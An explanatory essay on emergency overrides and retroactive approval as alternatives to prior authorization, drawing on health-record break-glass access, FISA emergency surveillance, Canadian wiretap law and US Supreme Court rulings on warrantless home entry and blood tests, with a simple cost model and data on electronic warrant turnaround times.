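# Emergency override and retroactive approval as alternatives to prior authorization

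## What it means to act first and seek approval afterwards

Many rules require prior authorization, which is permission from someone else before acting. Police officers usually need a judge's warrant to search a house, and hospital staff may need a patient's consent to open a restricted file. Such rules often have an emergency exception that lets the person act at once and answer for it later.

Australia's national health record system offers a simple example. A My Health Record is an online summary of a patient's conditions, allergies and medicines, and the patient can lock all or part of it with an access code. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, describes a typical emergency in *My Health Record emergency access function* (2024). An ambulance brings in a patient in critical condition after a car crash. Staff identify the patient from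 a driver's license and a Medicare card, but the hospital has no earlier records, and the patient is unconscious and cannot supply a code. The staff may then use the emergency access function. Once they confirm that the legal conditions are met, the software opens nearly the whole record for five days, after which the patient's own settings return.

The access code is the prior authorization here, and the patient gives it, as a judge would for a police search. The emergency access function is an emergency override: a rule or mechanism that lets someone act without prior authorization when they claim an emergency. After it is used, the system automatically notifies its operator, the Australian Digital Health Agency, which may ask the hospital to explain. If the agency looked at the facts and decided that the access was justified, that decision would be retroactive approval, also known as ratification.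 But the OAIC guidance contains no promise that anyone will make such a decision, and the hospital may hear nothing more.

A decision made after an action cannot prevent it. In *Hunter v. Southam* (1984), a leading judgment on searches, the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that protecting people from unjustified intrusion means stopping bad searches before they happen, which requires "a system of prior authorization, not one of subsequent validation". The court also said, in a passage it quoted again in *R. v. Tse* (2012), that it may not be reasonable to insist on prior authorization in every instance, and that such authorization is required where feasible. Emergency overrides are for cases where prior authorization is not feasible.

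In computing, this kind of override is called break-glass access. The system grants access that it would normally forbid, records it and flags it for review. *Controlled BTG*, a paper on networked medical devices, traces the name to breaking a physical barrier to reach a fire extinguisher or a hospital's crash cart. An older usage appears in *Break-Glass* (2004), from the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, a body of medical-equipment trade associations. There the term means a way for operators to get in when the normal login fails. That addresses a problem with proving identity, whereas the crash patient's doctors can prove who they are but lack permission.

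### Six choices in every design

Anyone who creates an emergency override, in a statute or in software, has to settle six questions. Any question they leave open is decided by default, usually in favor of the person who acts.

The trigger is the condition that must hold, or that the person acting must believe holds, before anyone may use the override. Most triggers depend on a reasonable belief, since the facts of an emergency are rarely certain at the time. Under the Australian trigger for a threat to an individual, staff must reasonably believe both that access is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. Inconvenience alone does not satisfy the second requirement, and OAIC warns that a patient who has merely forgotten the code should reset it.

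The invoker is the person or system that uses the override. Designs differ widely on who qualifies. In Australia, a community pharmacist can open a locked record if the trigger condition is met, and working in an emergency department gives a doctor no special right to do so. The US *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) is much more restrictive. Its emergency authorization procedure allows foreign intelligence surveillance to begin before a court order in urgent cases, but only if the Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General or one designated assistant approves.

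An override's scope is what it permits, and its duration is how long the permission lasts. A narrow scope permits only what the danger requires. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that an emergency entry gives police no basis to search a home beyond what the emergency and their own safety reasonably require. Software overrides tend to be less precise. An override that opens nearly all of a health record for five days may give far more access than treating one injury requires.

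The record is the surviving account of what the invoker did and why. A machine can log the user, time and file automatically, but the invoker has to supply the reason. The American Medical Association describes break-glass functions in some US hospital software that make users authenticate again and enter a specific reason before the chart opens. Recording reasons at the time is harder in the field, and the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that it is not practical for police officers to keep detailed notes during a crisis.

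In a review, a person or body, called the reviewer, judges the act after it has been taken. A design has to specify who the reviewer is and what triggers the review. Most of the confusion about these arrangements comes from the trigger.

When the reviewer declines to approve an act, the consequence of refusal can fall on what the act produced, as when a court excludes evidence, or on whoever invoked the override, as when a clinic faces a fine. If there is no consequence, the refusal only expresses disapproval.

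### Three kinds of review

Officials often defend an override by pointing out that it is "subject to review". The phrase covers three arrangements that have little in common.

The strictest arrangements require review by a deadline in every case. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), an Attorney General who authorizes emergency surveillance must at the same time inform a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which decides FISA applications. A full application must follow as soon as practicable and within seven days. This review happens even if no one complains and the target doesn't know about the surveillance. Without a court order, even if the court has not ruled, the surveillance must stop after seven days at the latest, and the government may not use what it gathered as evidence. A narrow exception, which applies only outside court proceedings,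 covers information that indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

Police entry into a home follows a second arrangement, in which review happens only if someone complains or a prosecution follows, so an entry that nobody challenges stands. *Case v. Montana* shows how much then depends on chance. William Case told his ex-girlfriend by phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a pop and then nothing, and called the police. Officers knocked, shouted through a window and saw an empty holster and what looked like a suicide note. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in without a warrant. Case emerged from a closet holding what looked like a gun, and an officer shot and wounded him. Prosecutors charged Case with assaulting an officer, and he asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the entry, so three levels of courts examined whether the officers should have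 gone in. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had acted lawfully. If the officers had found Case asleep and left, he would have faced no charge, and no judge would have considered the entry unless he had sued.

The third arrangement is no review at all. Legislators seldom choose it openly, but a power that looks reviewable can turn out not to be. Canada's emergency wiretap law, the subject of *R. v. Tse*, was an example. It let officers intercept private communications without a judge's approval when they reasonably believed that this was immediately necessary to prevent serious harm and that there was no time to get an authorization. In that case, police had used it after a woman began receiving calls from her father, who said kidnappers were holding him for ransom. About 24 hours later, they obtained a judge's authorization to continue.

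The court accepted the law's emergency trigger but struck the law down because officers did not have to tell anyone afterwards. A person whose door the police break down knows about it at once and can object. A secret wiretap, in the trial judge's words, is "undetectable, unknown and undiscoverable" to its targets unless the state later relies on it in a prosecution. All other targets had a right to challenge the police but no practical way to use it. The court said that notice to the people affected would be enough to fix this, though Parliament could choose another effective safeguard. It would also welcome reports to Parliament, but the constitution did not require them, partly because such reports involve no active oversight of any particular wiretap.

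The difference between these arrangements first affects the person deciding whether to act. An Attorney General who must apply to a judge within a week has reason to consider beforehand whether the application will succeed. An officer whose entry will come before a court only if it leads to a charge has less reason to consider whether the court would uphold it, at least where the occupant is unlikely to sue.

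Outside observers can judge the whole practice by its refusal rate, the share of reviewed overrides that the reviewer declines to approve, only when every use is reviewed. If courts approved nearly every emergency entry that reached them through a criminal trial, observers would still learn little about emergency entries in general, because entries that turn up nothing never reach a criminal court, and mistaken alarms are probably most common among those. Even when every use is reviewed, a low refusal rate may reflect either careful use of the override or a lenient reviewer.

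Break-glass access to Australian health records does not fit neatly into any of the three arrangements. The Australian Digital Health Agency says it monitors every use of the function, so no patient has to complain. But monitoring does not require a decision on each case, and the agency chooses when to ask questions. Patients can look up the access in their record's history or, as OAIC explains in *Emergency access to your My Health Record*, ask for an email or text message whenever it happens. Those who check the history or sign up for messages get the notice that Canadian wiretap targets lacked.

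Much of the remaining burden falls on the clinics themselves, and the evidence that they meet it is poor. For its *Handling of personal information* assessment, OAIC surveyed 150 general practice clinics and 150 pharmacies, chosen because the agency's logs showed that they had used emergency access in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% reported no emergency access that year. Only 28% said that they made a record each time, and fewer than 13% reviewed their system's access logs. The person who filled in the survey may not have been the one who opened the record, so the 65% figure is not evidence of concealment. It does suggest that many of these organizations had nobody in a position to review how emergency access was used.

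### Three overrides compared

The table compares the three examples. The police column covers entry to give emergency aid under US constitutional law, and the hospital column covers the Australian system. US lawyers often use the term "exigent circumstances" more broadly, for an urgent need that makes a search or entry reasonable without a warrant, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* (2026) uses it only for urgent police work against crime, such as preventing the destruction of evidence.

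| Choice | Police entry | FISA emergency authorization | Hospital break-glass access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that an occupant faces serious injury | Grounds for a court order, but no time to get one | Reasonable belief in a serious threat, with consent impracticable |
| Invoker | Officers at the scene | Attorney General or one of two senior officials | Staff of a healthcare provider |
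| Scope and duration | Only what the emergency requires | Surveillance for up to seven days | Nearly the whole record for five days |
| Record | No fixed form | Formal application to the court | Automatic log plus the provider's own notes |
| Review | By a court, after a charge or lawsuit | By the FISC, on an application due within seven days | By the system operator, at its discretion |
| Consequence of refusal | Loss of evidence at trial | End of surveillance and limits on using its product | Civil or criminal penalties |

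Within each column, a strict choice seems to make up for a loose one. Police entry has the loosest rules for records and review, but the person affected can see it and its scope ends with the emergency. FISA surveillance is secret and can run for days, but Congress required a senior official to invoke it and a judge to review it. The hospital system lets a very wide class of people invoke the override and makes review discretionary, so it depends a good deal on the log and the threat of penalties.

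One recurring question is how often people abuse these exceptions or let them become routine. The override rate, the number of uses as a share of all comparable acts, is a useful measure, but it cannot separate abuse from habit. Haysom (2021), in *Are you using the My Health Record 'break glass' function appropriately?*, cites a 2019 finding by Australia's national auditor that only 8.2% of uses were as intended, and concludes that the rest were inappropriate. That may be too harsh. In the later OAIC survey, 65 respondents gave the patient's consent as a reason for using the function, which the law may permit but which has nothing to do with an emergency. Only 5% of respondents failed to give any lawful reason, although many others did not know why their staff had used the function or that they had used it at all. These responses suggest that an exception can become routine without much bad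 faith.

The second question is whether an AI system could be trusted with an override. It takes one form when officials use an AI system before getting the approval normally required, and another when the invoker is an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text. The six choices apply to both, but they developed around human invokers. A pharmacist who opens a locked record without cause risks a penalty and can be expected to weigh that risk beforehand. For an AI agent, a designer would have to find a substitute for that penalty or rely more heavily on the other five choices.

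## Deciding whether prior authorization is too slow

Prior authorization delays people who have good reason to act. If people may act first, some will act without good reason, and later review will catch only some of those acts and undo only some of the harm. The first decision, whether to have an override at all, depends on whether the delays would do more harm than the unjustified acts.

### Comparing the two losses

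We can compare prior authorization with override and later review using a simple model. Let c be the harm from delaying each justified act. Let q be the share of overrides that a perfect prior check would have refused, and L the harm each of them does. Later review catches a share d of these unjustified acts and repairs a share r of the harm they caused, so a share 1 − dr of the total harm from unjustified acts remains.

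If everyone must wait, the average loss per act is c(1 − q), because a perfect check delays the justified acts and blocks the others. If everyone may act first, the average loss is qL(1 − dr). Acting first is therefore cheaper when

c(1 − q) > qL(1 − dr).

Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and an unjustified act does 100. These numbers are invented, and changing them can easily change the answer to whether prior authorization is too slow.

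| Case | q | dr | Loss from waiting | Loss from acting first | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good review and repair | 2% | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.40 | Acting first |
| Harm beyond repair | 2% | 0 | 0.98 | 2.00 | Waiting |
| Lax review, more misuse | 10% | 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.00 | Waiting |

A dr of 0.8 is hard to reach. Reviewers would have to, for example, catch every unjustified act and repair 80% of the harm, or catch 80% of the acts and repair all of the harm they caused. If reviewers caught only half, dr could not exceed 0.5, even if they repaired all the harm from those acts. The third case is also favorable to the override, because lax reviewers would probably catch fewer unjustified acts as well as encourage more of them.

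The two losses are equal when q = c / (c + L(1 − dr)). If L = 100c and dr = 0.8, q is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If nobody can repair the harm, dr = 0 and q is 1/101, or about 1%.

A designer cannot look up q beforehand, because it depends on the design. A vague trigger, a large class of invokers or a refusal without consequences all tend to raise it. A low refusal rate under prior authorization does not show that q would be low without it. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) found in *Unwarranted Warrants?* that judges in Utah eventually approved about 98% of electronic warrant applications, but this does not mean that q is 2%. The officers knew that a judge would see each application, and some may have dropped weak ones for that reason. The judges also approved some applications that they should have refused. In a random sample of approved applications, the researchers found some that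 were unconstitutionally vague or relied on uncorroborated evidence.

The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- It uses averages, although one rule may cover cases in which delay costs nothing and cases in which it costs a life. A designer may need to run the comparison separately for each class of case.
- It ignores the cost of running either kind of review, and the justified acts that a prior check would wrongly refuse.
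- It adds up losses that fall on different people. Delay may hurt a crime victim, while an unjustified search hurts a stranger.
- It ignores people who change their behavior because they fear intrusion, such as patients who withhold information from a doctor.
- It assumes that the prior check is perfect.

To relax the last assumption, suppose the check stops only a share s of unjustified acts, and later review works equally well on those that get through. The right side of the inequality becomes sqL(1 − dr), so there is little benefit in waiting for a check that approves nearly everything. In the third case above, a check that stopped only a quarter of unjustified acts would reduce that side from 2.00 to 0.50, and acting first would again be the better choice.

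### Missouri v. McNeely

The main alternative to an override is a faster prior check, which reduces c, the harm from delay. In the first case in the table, the loss is 0.98 from waiting and 0.40 from acting first. If a faster check cut c to a quarter of its value, the loss from waiting would fall to about 0.25, and the override would no longer be worth having.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this kind of choice in *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013). At about 2:08 a.m., a Missouri police officer stopped Tyler McNeely's truck for speeding and crossing the center line. McNeely had bloodshot eyes and slurred speech, and he refused a breath test. The officer arrested him, drove him to a hospital and, without trying to get a warrant, had a technician draw his blood over his objection at about 2:35. The sample showed a blood alcohol level of 0.154%, nearly twice the legal limit of 0.08%. The Missouri courts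 excluded the result from evidence.

In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the state argued that every drunk-driving case was an emergency because the body continuously breaks down alcohol, destroying evidence. It relied on *Schmerber v. California* (1966), in which the Supreme Court had allowed a blood test without a warrant. But police in *Schmerber* had spent time investigating a crash and getting the driver to a hospital, whereas McNeely was pulled over in a routine stop.

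The Court ruled against Missouri in April 2013. According to SCOTUSblog's *Missouri v. McNeely*, the vote was 5–4, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the opinion. Although the vote was close, only Justice Clarence Thomas would have accepted the automatic rule. The majority held that the fading of alcohol from the blood can create an emergency but does not always do so, and that courts must look at all the circumstances. If officers can reasonably get a warrant before the blood draw without significantly undermining the test, they must get one.

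Part of the reasoning concerned how quickly the evidence disappears. A suspect can flush drugs in seconds, but alcohol leaves the blood gradually and fairly predictably. According to trial court testimony, the level usually falls by 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour once the body has absorbed the alcohol. At the faster rate, McNeely would have needed more than three and a half hours to fall to the legal limit, so a 15-minute wait would have done little harm to the prosecution's case. A driver at 0.09% could reach the limit in half an hour at that rate. Experts can estimate an earlier level from a later test, but a long delay makes the estimate less certain.

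Sotomayor also considered how quickly officers could get a warrant. Federal law had allowed judges to issue warrants by telephone since 1977, and most states now allowed applications by telephone, email or video. One officer could also apply while another drove the suspect to the hospital. She accepted that warrants still take time to write and review and that a judge may be unavailable late at night, so officers could sometimes go ahead without one. But she argued that a blanket exception might weaken states' incentive to speed up warrants.

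Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two other justices, proposed a clearer test. An officer who had time to apply for a warrant before the blood could be drawn would have to apply, but could go ahead if no answer had come when the medical staff were ready. This rule is easy to follow and adds no delay. Sotomayor, writing for four justices on this point, replied that it would produce odd results, such as letting an officer who happened to stop a driver near an emergency room skip the warrant even if getting one would delay the blood draw only slightly.

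### How long electronic warrants take

A telephone warrant can be simple. Under Minnesota's rules, an officer writes out a copy of the warrant and reads it to a judge, who records the words and may tell the officer to sign the judge's name. Electronic systems replace the reading with a form. In Utah, the officer picks a template, fills in the facts and submits it. The system alerts the judge on call by email, pager or text message. The judge then opens the application and approves it or gives a reason for denying it. By 2018 more than 40 states had some kind of electronic warrant system.

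The best measurements come from Utah, where the software logs when a judge first opens an application. de Figueiredo and colleagues analyzed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, reviewed by about 120 judges. The median time from opening to decision was 3 minutes 3 seconds overall and 1 minute 58 seconds for approved drunk-driving warrants. These figures exclude the time the officer spent writing the application and any wait before the judge opened it. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) gives a less precise figure. It reports that more than 8,400 electronic warrants were served in Utah in the year from April 2016, and that judges approved more than half of them within 10 minutes.

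Total times are harder to find. *Practices for Implementing Expedited Search Warrant Programs* (Symoun, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) includes some, collected for the US road-safety agency. Most came from interviews with officials involved in the programs, who cited no samples and had reason to view the results favorably. Iowa Courts' *Electronic Search Warrants and Iowa's Rural Courts* gives figures from December 2022, also without a sample. The table lists these times beside the Utah measurement.

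| Place | What the time covers | Electronic process | Older process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Judge's review only | Median of about 3 minutes | Not measured |
| Maryland State Police | Drafting, then review and return | 15–45 minutes, then usually 10–30 | 3 hours or more |
| Minnesota | Application and approval | 10–15 minutes on average | Often 2 hours or more |
| Arizona | Getting the warrant | 15–20 minutes on average | Up to several hours |
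| San Bernardino County, California | Getting the warrant | As little as 30 minutes | Up to 2 hours |
| Colorado's rural 12th District | Getting the warrant | As little as 1 hour | Up to 2 hours |
| Iowa | Judge's time if electronic, whole process if on paper | 5–10 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

The Iowa comparison overstates the time saved, because it compares only the judge's part of the electronic process with the whole paper process. Even so, the places with total times all report large savings, fairly clearly because officers no longer have to drive to a courthouse or, at night, to a judge's home. The judge's reading was not what made the paper process slow. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

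### Narrowing the exception as the check gets faster

These savings suggest that an override created because permission takes too long should be narrowed each time the check gets faster. In the model, reducing the harm of delay from 1 to 0.25 lowers the break-even value of q from 4.8% to about 1.2%. An override that was worth having under the old check may therefore do more harm than good under the new one, even if nobody has started to misuse it.

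Courts sometimes narrow the emergency exception before states make warrants faster to obtain. Maryland developed its electronic warrant system after *McNeely*, and Minnesota added search warrants to its existing electronic charging system after a state court ruled in 2015 that police needed a warrant to test a driver's blood or urine. Both examples support Sotomayor's point about incentives. Utah, by contrast, launched its electronic system in 2008, a year after its Supreme Court upheld a warrantless blood test in a case where the urgency probably came from the slowness of applying in person.

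An exception that applies when there is "no time to get a court order" covers fewer cases as orders become quicker, while one that names a situation, such as any drunk-driving arrest, keeps the same scope until someone amends it. The drawback of the first kind is that the person acting has to estimate how long permission would take, which varies from place to place. In parts of Colorado's 12th District, the phone or internet signal is so weak that officers return to the station to apply. Publishing current local turnaround times would make the estimate easier for officers and for the judges who later review it.

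Making prior authorization faster does not help when the person who must give it cannot respond. For example, if a crash patient is unconscious and doctors need their locked health record, no software can get the access code from the patient. To require prior authorization in such cases, a designer would have to let someone else give it.

A more general objection is that assembling the facts often takes longer than reaching a judge, and the Maryland figures support this. Drafting takes 15 to 45 minutes, while review and return usually take 10 to 30, so drafting is about 60% of the total at both ends of the range. In Utah, where judges already decide in about three minutes, faster review would save almost no time.

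How far this justifies an override depends on why the facts take time. If officers are still gathering them, an override doesn't help much, because an officer who lacks grounds for a warrant will often lack grounds for the emergency exception too. If officers know the facts but need time to write them down, the delay is a real drawback of the check, but a designer can reduce it. Orange County, California, uses a short form with checkboxes for common signs of drunk driving. This works because such cases are alike. In Utah, the median application had 659 words for motor vehicle offenses and 1,416 for vice and morals offenses. A form will save less time where the facts are unusual.

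Another way to save time is to require less information before approval. An officer could give a judge the essential facts by telephone, under oath, and file the full account later. FISA's emergency authorization also puts a quick approval before a full application, although critics complain that even the quick approval is slow. The objection that prior authorization is too slow remains strongest when someone could be harmed within seconds or minutes. An officer who hears screaming inside a house knows enough to act but has no time even to call a judge, and no likely improvement in the warrant process would make the call fast enough.

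Faster checks may also be less careful. Pearl (2023), in *On Warrants & Waiting*, argues that the inconvenience of traditional warrants made police prepare carefully and discouraged weak applications, and that electronic systems remove this discipline and encourage careless review. The Utah data give the argument some support. Applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, and the length of an application was almost uncorrelated with the time a judge spent on it. de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the applications they approved.

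It is less clear that electronic systems caused this. The judges in the 1985 study were just as quick, and applications may have risen because more evidence is now digital or because officers sought warrants for searches they would once have made without one. Pearl's argument still limits the practical rule, because although a faster check lowers c in the model, the case for narrowing the exception weakens if it also lowers s, the share of bad acts that the check stops. The Supreme Court set a similar condition in *McNeely*, giving weight to faster warrants that preserve the judge's role as a check on the police.

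A careless approval can leave the person searched worse off than no approval, because a search is much harder to challenge once a judge has signed a warrant, even after a minute's reading. If officers search without a warrant, prosecutors have to persuade a court that there was an emergency. But US courts generally admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith.

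## Defining an emergency in the law of warrantless searches

How courts define an emergency determines what prosecutors have to show. US judges have worked on that definition for decades, and their decisions about police entry into homes cover most of the choices involved in writing a trigger for an emergency override.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows judges to issue warrants only on probable cause. Probable cause means a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an officer who found cocaine in a car had probable cause to arrest all three people in it. The amendment does not say when police need a warrant, but the Supreme Court presumes that a search of a home without one is unreasonable.

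Exigent circumstances can overcome the presumption that a warrantless search is unreasonable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lange v. California* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan described them as situations with a "compelling need for official action and no time to secure a warrant". A serious crime is not enough if police can safely wait for a judge, nor is a lack of time if waiting would do no harm. Most of the leading cases involve three kinds of emergency.

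| Emergency | What police need before entering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to an injured or threatened person | An objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously hurt or about to be | A fight visible through a kitchen door |
| Pursuit of a fleeing suspect | Probable cause for an arrest that they began in a public place, and sometimes a further reason for haste | A drug suspect who steps back from her doorway into the house |
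| Imminent destruction of evidence | Probable cause, and reason to think the evidence will be gone before a warrant arrives | Sounds suggesting that people inside are getting rid of drugs |

The Court has also allowed entry to fight a fire, to keep a suspect from escaping and to protect officers.

In pursuit and evidence cases, the emergency excuses police from going to a judge, but they still need the grounds a judge would have required. Emergency aid is different because there may be no crime. For example, a judge could not issue an ordinary search warrant to help someone who has collapsed alone at home.

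However, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the broad purpose of helping people does not by itself justify entering a home without a warrant. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), police visited a man whose wife had said he was suicidal. He talked to them on his porch and agreed to go to a hospital. After he left, they went inside and took his two handguns. Lower courts approved this as "community caretaking", a term for police work such as helping stranded drivers. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. The officers had never argued that anyone in the house needed emergency aid.

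A trigger can also be too strict. Justice Samuel Alito raised this concern in *Caniglia*, Courthouse News reported. Many elderly people live alone, and one who falls and cannot call for help may be less likely to recover with each hour that passes. If police had to wait for clear proof of injury, they would reach many of these people too late.

### Facts or motives

At about 3 a.m. one July night in 2000, four officers answered a complaint about a loud party in Brigham City, Utah. They heard shouting, went around the back and saw four adults in the kitchen trying to restrain a teenager. The teenager broke free and punched one of the adults, who spat blood into the sink. An officer opened the screen door and called out, but nobody noticed, so he stepped inside and called out again. The fight stopped, and the officers arrested several people for minor offenses.

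Three levels of Utah courts found the entry unlawful. The state's supreme court thought the punch had not caused a serious enough injury, and that the officers had come to enforce the law and had not tried to help the injured adult. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, the NACDL's *Brigham City v. Stuart* brief, filed by an association of criminal defense lawyers, argued that judges must ask about an officer's primary purpose when police search without a warrant or probable cause.

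In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the officers' motive does not matter. Police need no warrant to go into a home when the facts give them objectively reasonable grounds to think that an occupant is seriously hurt or about to be. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officers need not wait, like a boxing referee, until a fight becomes too one-sided.

An objective test is easier to review because a judge can examine what the officers saw and heard, whereas an officer may have several motives and can easily claim the best one. The test also restrains officers who are sincere but wrong. The UNC School of Government's *Case v. Montana Attempts to Clarify the Emergency Aid Exception* (2026) describes *Reed v. Campbell County*, in which a neighbor reported a possible domestic dispute. Officers noticed nothing amiss, except that one thought a woman he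 saw through a window looked "timid". They forced their way in and held a man at gunpoint. A federal appeals court let the man's lawsuit proceed because the call was vague and the officer's impression of the woman was purely subjective.

### Fixed categories or case-by-case judgment

Arthur Lange drove past a California highway patrol officer while playing loud music and honking his horn. The officer followed and turned on his overhead lights when Lange was about a hundred feet from home. Lange drove into his garage. The officer went in after him and noticed signs of drunkenness. A blood test later showed that Lange's blood alcohol level was more than three times the legal limit.

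California's courts upheld the entry under a rule that chasing a suspect is always an emergency, even if the suspected crime is a misdemeanor, the less serious class of offense. The misdemeanor in this case was failing to stop for the officer's signal. The state gave up defending the rule, so the Supreme Court appointed a lawyer to argue for it.

The Court rejected the rule and sent the case back. It told judges to consider all the circumstances, as it had for blood tests in *McNeely*. Misdemeanors range from violence to minor offenses such as playing music too loudly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Hot Pursuit Doctrine and Fleeing Misdemeanor Suspects* (2021) notes the Court's point that people may flee out of fear or diminished capacity, with no plan to destroy evidence or hurt anyone. Officers must wait for a warrant if they can do so without risking the destruction of evidence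 or injury to anyone.

Roberts, joined by Alito, preferred a general rule that hot pursuit justifies entry, with exceptions for unusual cases. He thought an officer who stopped to work out whether an offense was a felony or a misdemeanor might lose the suspect or leave people in the house in danger. Justice Brett Kavanaugh doubted that the choice of rule mattered much, since most chases also involve a risk of escape, violence or lost evidence.

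If Kavanaugh is right about most chases, the case-by-case rule rarely hinders police, and it protects people like Lange in the remaining ones. But it is harder to apply than a fixed category in the few seconds before a door closes. A fixed category makes most sense where nearly every case in it is urgent and the officer has no time to identify the exceptions. Misdemeanor flight seems too varied for that. The decision did not change the rule on fleeing felons, so the law still uses a rough category for more serious crimes.

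### Emergencies that police cause

A person who can create the conditions for an override can use it almost at will. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Kentucky v. King* (2011). Police in Lexington, Kentucky, had chased a man who sold crack cocaine to an informant in a staged purchase. They entered a breezeway in an apartment building, heard a door shut and smelled marijuana. The man had gone into one of two apartments at the end, but they did not know which. They banged on the left door, where the smell came from, and shouted that they were police. They heard movement that they took for people destroying evidence, and kicked in the door.

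The drug seller was in the apartment on the right. Officers found drugs in the apartment on the left, along with Hollis King, his girlfriend, and a guest who was smoking marijuana. King received an 11-year sentence.

Kentucky's supreme court ruled for King because police could have foreseen that knocking would lead the occupants to destroy evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 8–1. It held that police may rely on an emergency they caused unless they caused it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. Police may knock on a door, as anyone may, and the people inside may ignore the knock or refuse entry.

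Lower courts had tried several stricter tests, and Alito's majority opinion rejected them all:

- **Bad faith.** Some courts asked whether officers had set out to avoid the warrant requirement. Alito replied that this would bring back the inquiry into motive that the Court had rejected in *Brigham City*.
- **Foreseeability.** Under Kentucky's test, a judge would have to decide how predictable the destruction of evidence had to be. Alito asked what would happen if the suspect might have entered any of 20 apartments and police had picked one at random.
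- **Time to get a warrant.** Some courts faulted officers who already had probable cause and knocked anyway. Alito gave proper reasons for doing so, such as talking to the occupants, asking for consent or gathering enough evidence for a broader warrant.
- **Good police practice.** Alito thought this test gave officers no clear guidance and let judges second-guess police agencies.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that police could now "knock, listen, then break the door down" even when they had ample time to get a warrant. Nothing suggested that the people in King's apartment knew police were nearby before the knock, so they had no reason to destroy evidence. She would have required the urgency to exist when police arrived.

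Alito's strongest point is that people usually destroy evidence because they fear the police, so excluding every emergency that police cause would leave little of this exception. But his rule gives officers with probable cause a reason to knock before they apply for a warrant. If nobody reacts, they have lost little, and if they hear movement, they may be able to go in at once. A designer could remove that incentive by denying the override to anyone who had the grounds and time to seek permission before acting. This would sometimes stop officers from resolving a case through a harmless conversation, but that drawback is probably smaller now that some judges decide warrant applications in minutes.

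The Court left it to Kentucky's supreme court to decide whether the noises in King's apartment showed a real emergency. The state supreme court had doubted that the sound of people moving was enough, although two lower state courts had found one.

### How sure police must be

*Brigham City* settled what police must believe but left unclear how much evidence they need. Three federal appeals courts required probable cause to believe that someone needed help, and three others did not. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Case v. Montana*, which it decided on January 14, 2026.

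According to Howe, in *Court finds police properly entered man's home despite absence of a warrant*, the events took place in the town of Anaconda in 2021. Besides the pop and the silence that followed, William Case's ex-girlfriend heard a click like the cocking of a gun during his suicidal phone call. When she said she would call the police, he answered that he would shoot them too. The officers knew that Case had threatened suicide before, at the school where he worked, and had once confronted police in what looked like an attempt to make them kill him ("suicide by cop").

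The officers therefore thought Case might be bleeding inside or waiting for them with a gun. They sent for their chief, who joined them before they went in with long-barreled guns and a ballistic shield. One officer shot Case in the abdomen, and another then gave him first aid. Case recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer.

Montana's supreme court upheld the entry because specific facts would have led an experienced officer to suspect that someone needed help. That wording was close to "reasonable suspicion", the low standard that police must meet to stop someone briefly on the street. Case argued that police should need probable cause instead, since the law protects the home above all other places even when officers want to help. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that supported him, argued that the common law of the 1700s let officers enter homes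 without a warrant in only three situations, none of which was emergency aid, and required more than probable cause in each. For example, officers could enter to stop a violent fight only if they saw or heard it themselves.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both standards. Kagan wrote that probable cause gets its meaning from criminal investigations, where judges have long assessed how likely police are to find evidence or contraband. That experience is little help in judging whether someone has been hurt. She also rejected Montana's standard because it resembled the one for street stops. The Court kept the existing test, which requires an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that an occupant is seriously injured or about to be. The call, the empty holster, the apparent note and the silence satisfied it.

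Case also argued that the police had created the danger, since he was most likely to die in a shootout provoked by their entry. He said this risk explained why they had waited 40 minutes. Kagan replied that the risk was one circumstance among several and explained only part of the delay. The officers still had reason to think that Case had shot himself or soon would.

A fixed level of certainty fits emergencies badly because the evidence police need should depend on the harm that could result from entering or staying out. Kagan did not argue this way, but a calculation with invented numbers illustrates the point. Suppose an unnecessary entry does 1 unit of harm and a failure to help someone in danger does 50. Entry is then the better choice if the chance that someone needs help is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the entry may itself start a shooting, an unnecessary one might do 10 units of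 harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17%.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's concurrence addressed the second of those risks. She cited research finding that people with serious mental illness are seven times more likely than the general population to die in encounters with police, and a *Washington Post* count of 178 cases over two years in which officers shot and killed people they had been called to help. In some crises, she wrote, it may be more reasonable for officers to talk from a distance, telephone the person, bring in relatives or send for trained negotiators. She thought several facts in *Case* suggested that the man was waiting for a confrontation, but she voted to uphold the entry because the click, the pop and the silence suggested that he had already shot himself.

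Justice Neil Gorsuch based the exception on property law rather than on judges' sense of what is reasonable. For centuries, private citizens could enter someone else's house to prevent serious physical harm if entry reasonably appeared necessary, even if it turned out not to be. Officers generally had the same privileges, so they could enter too, but they could do no more than the emergency required.

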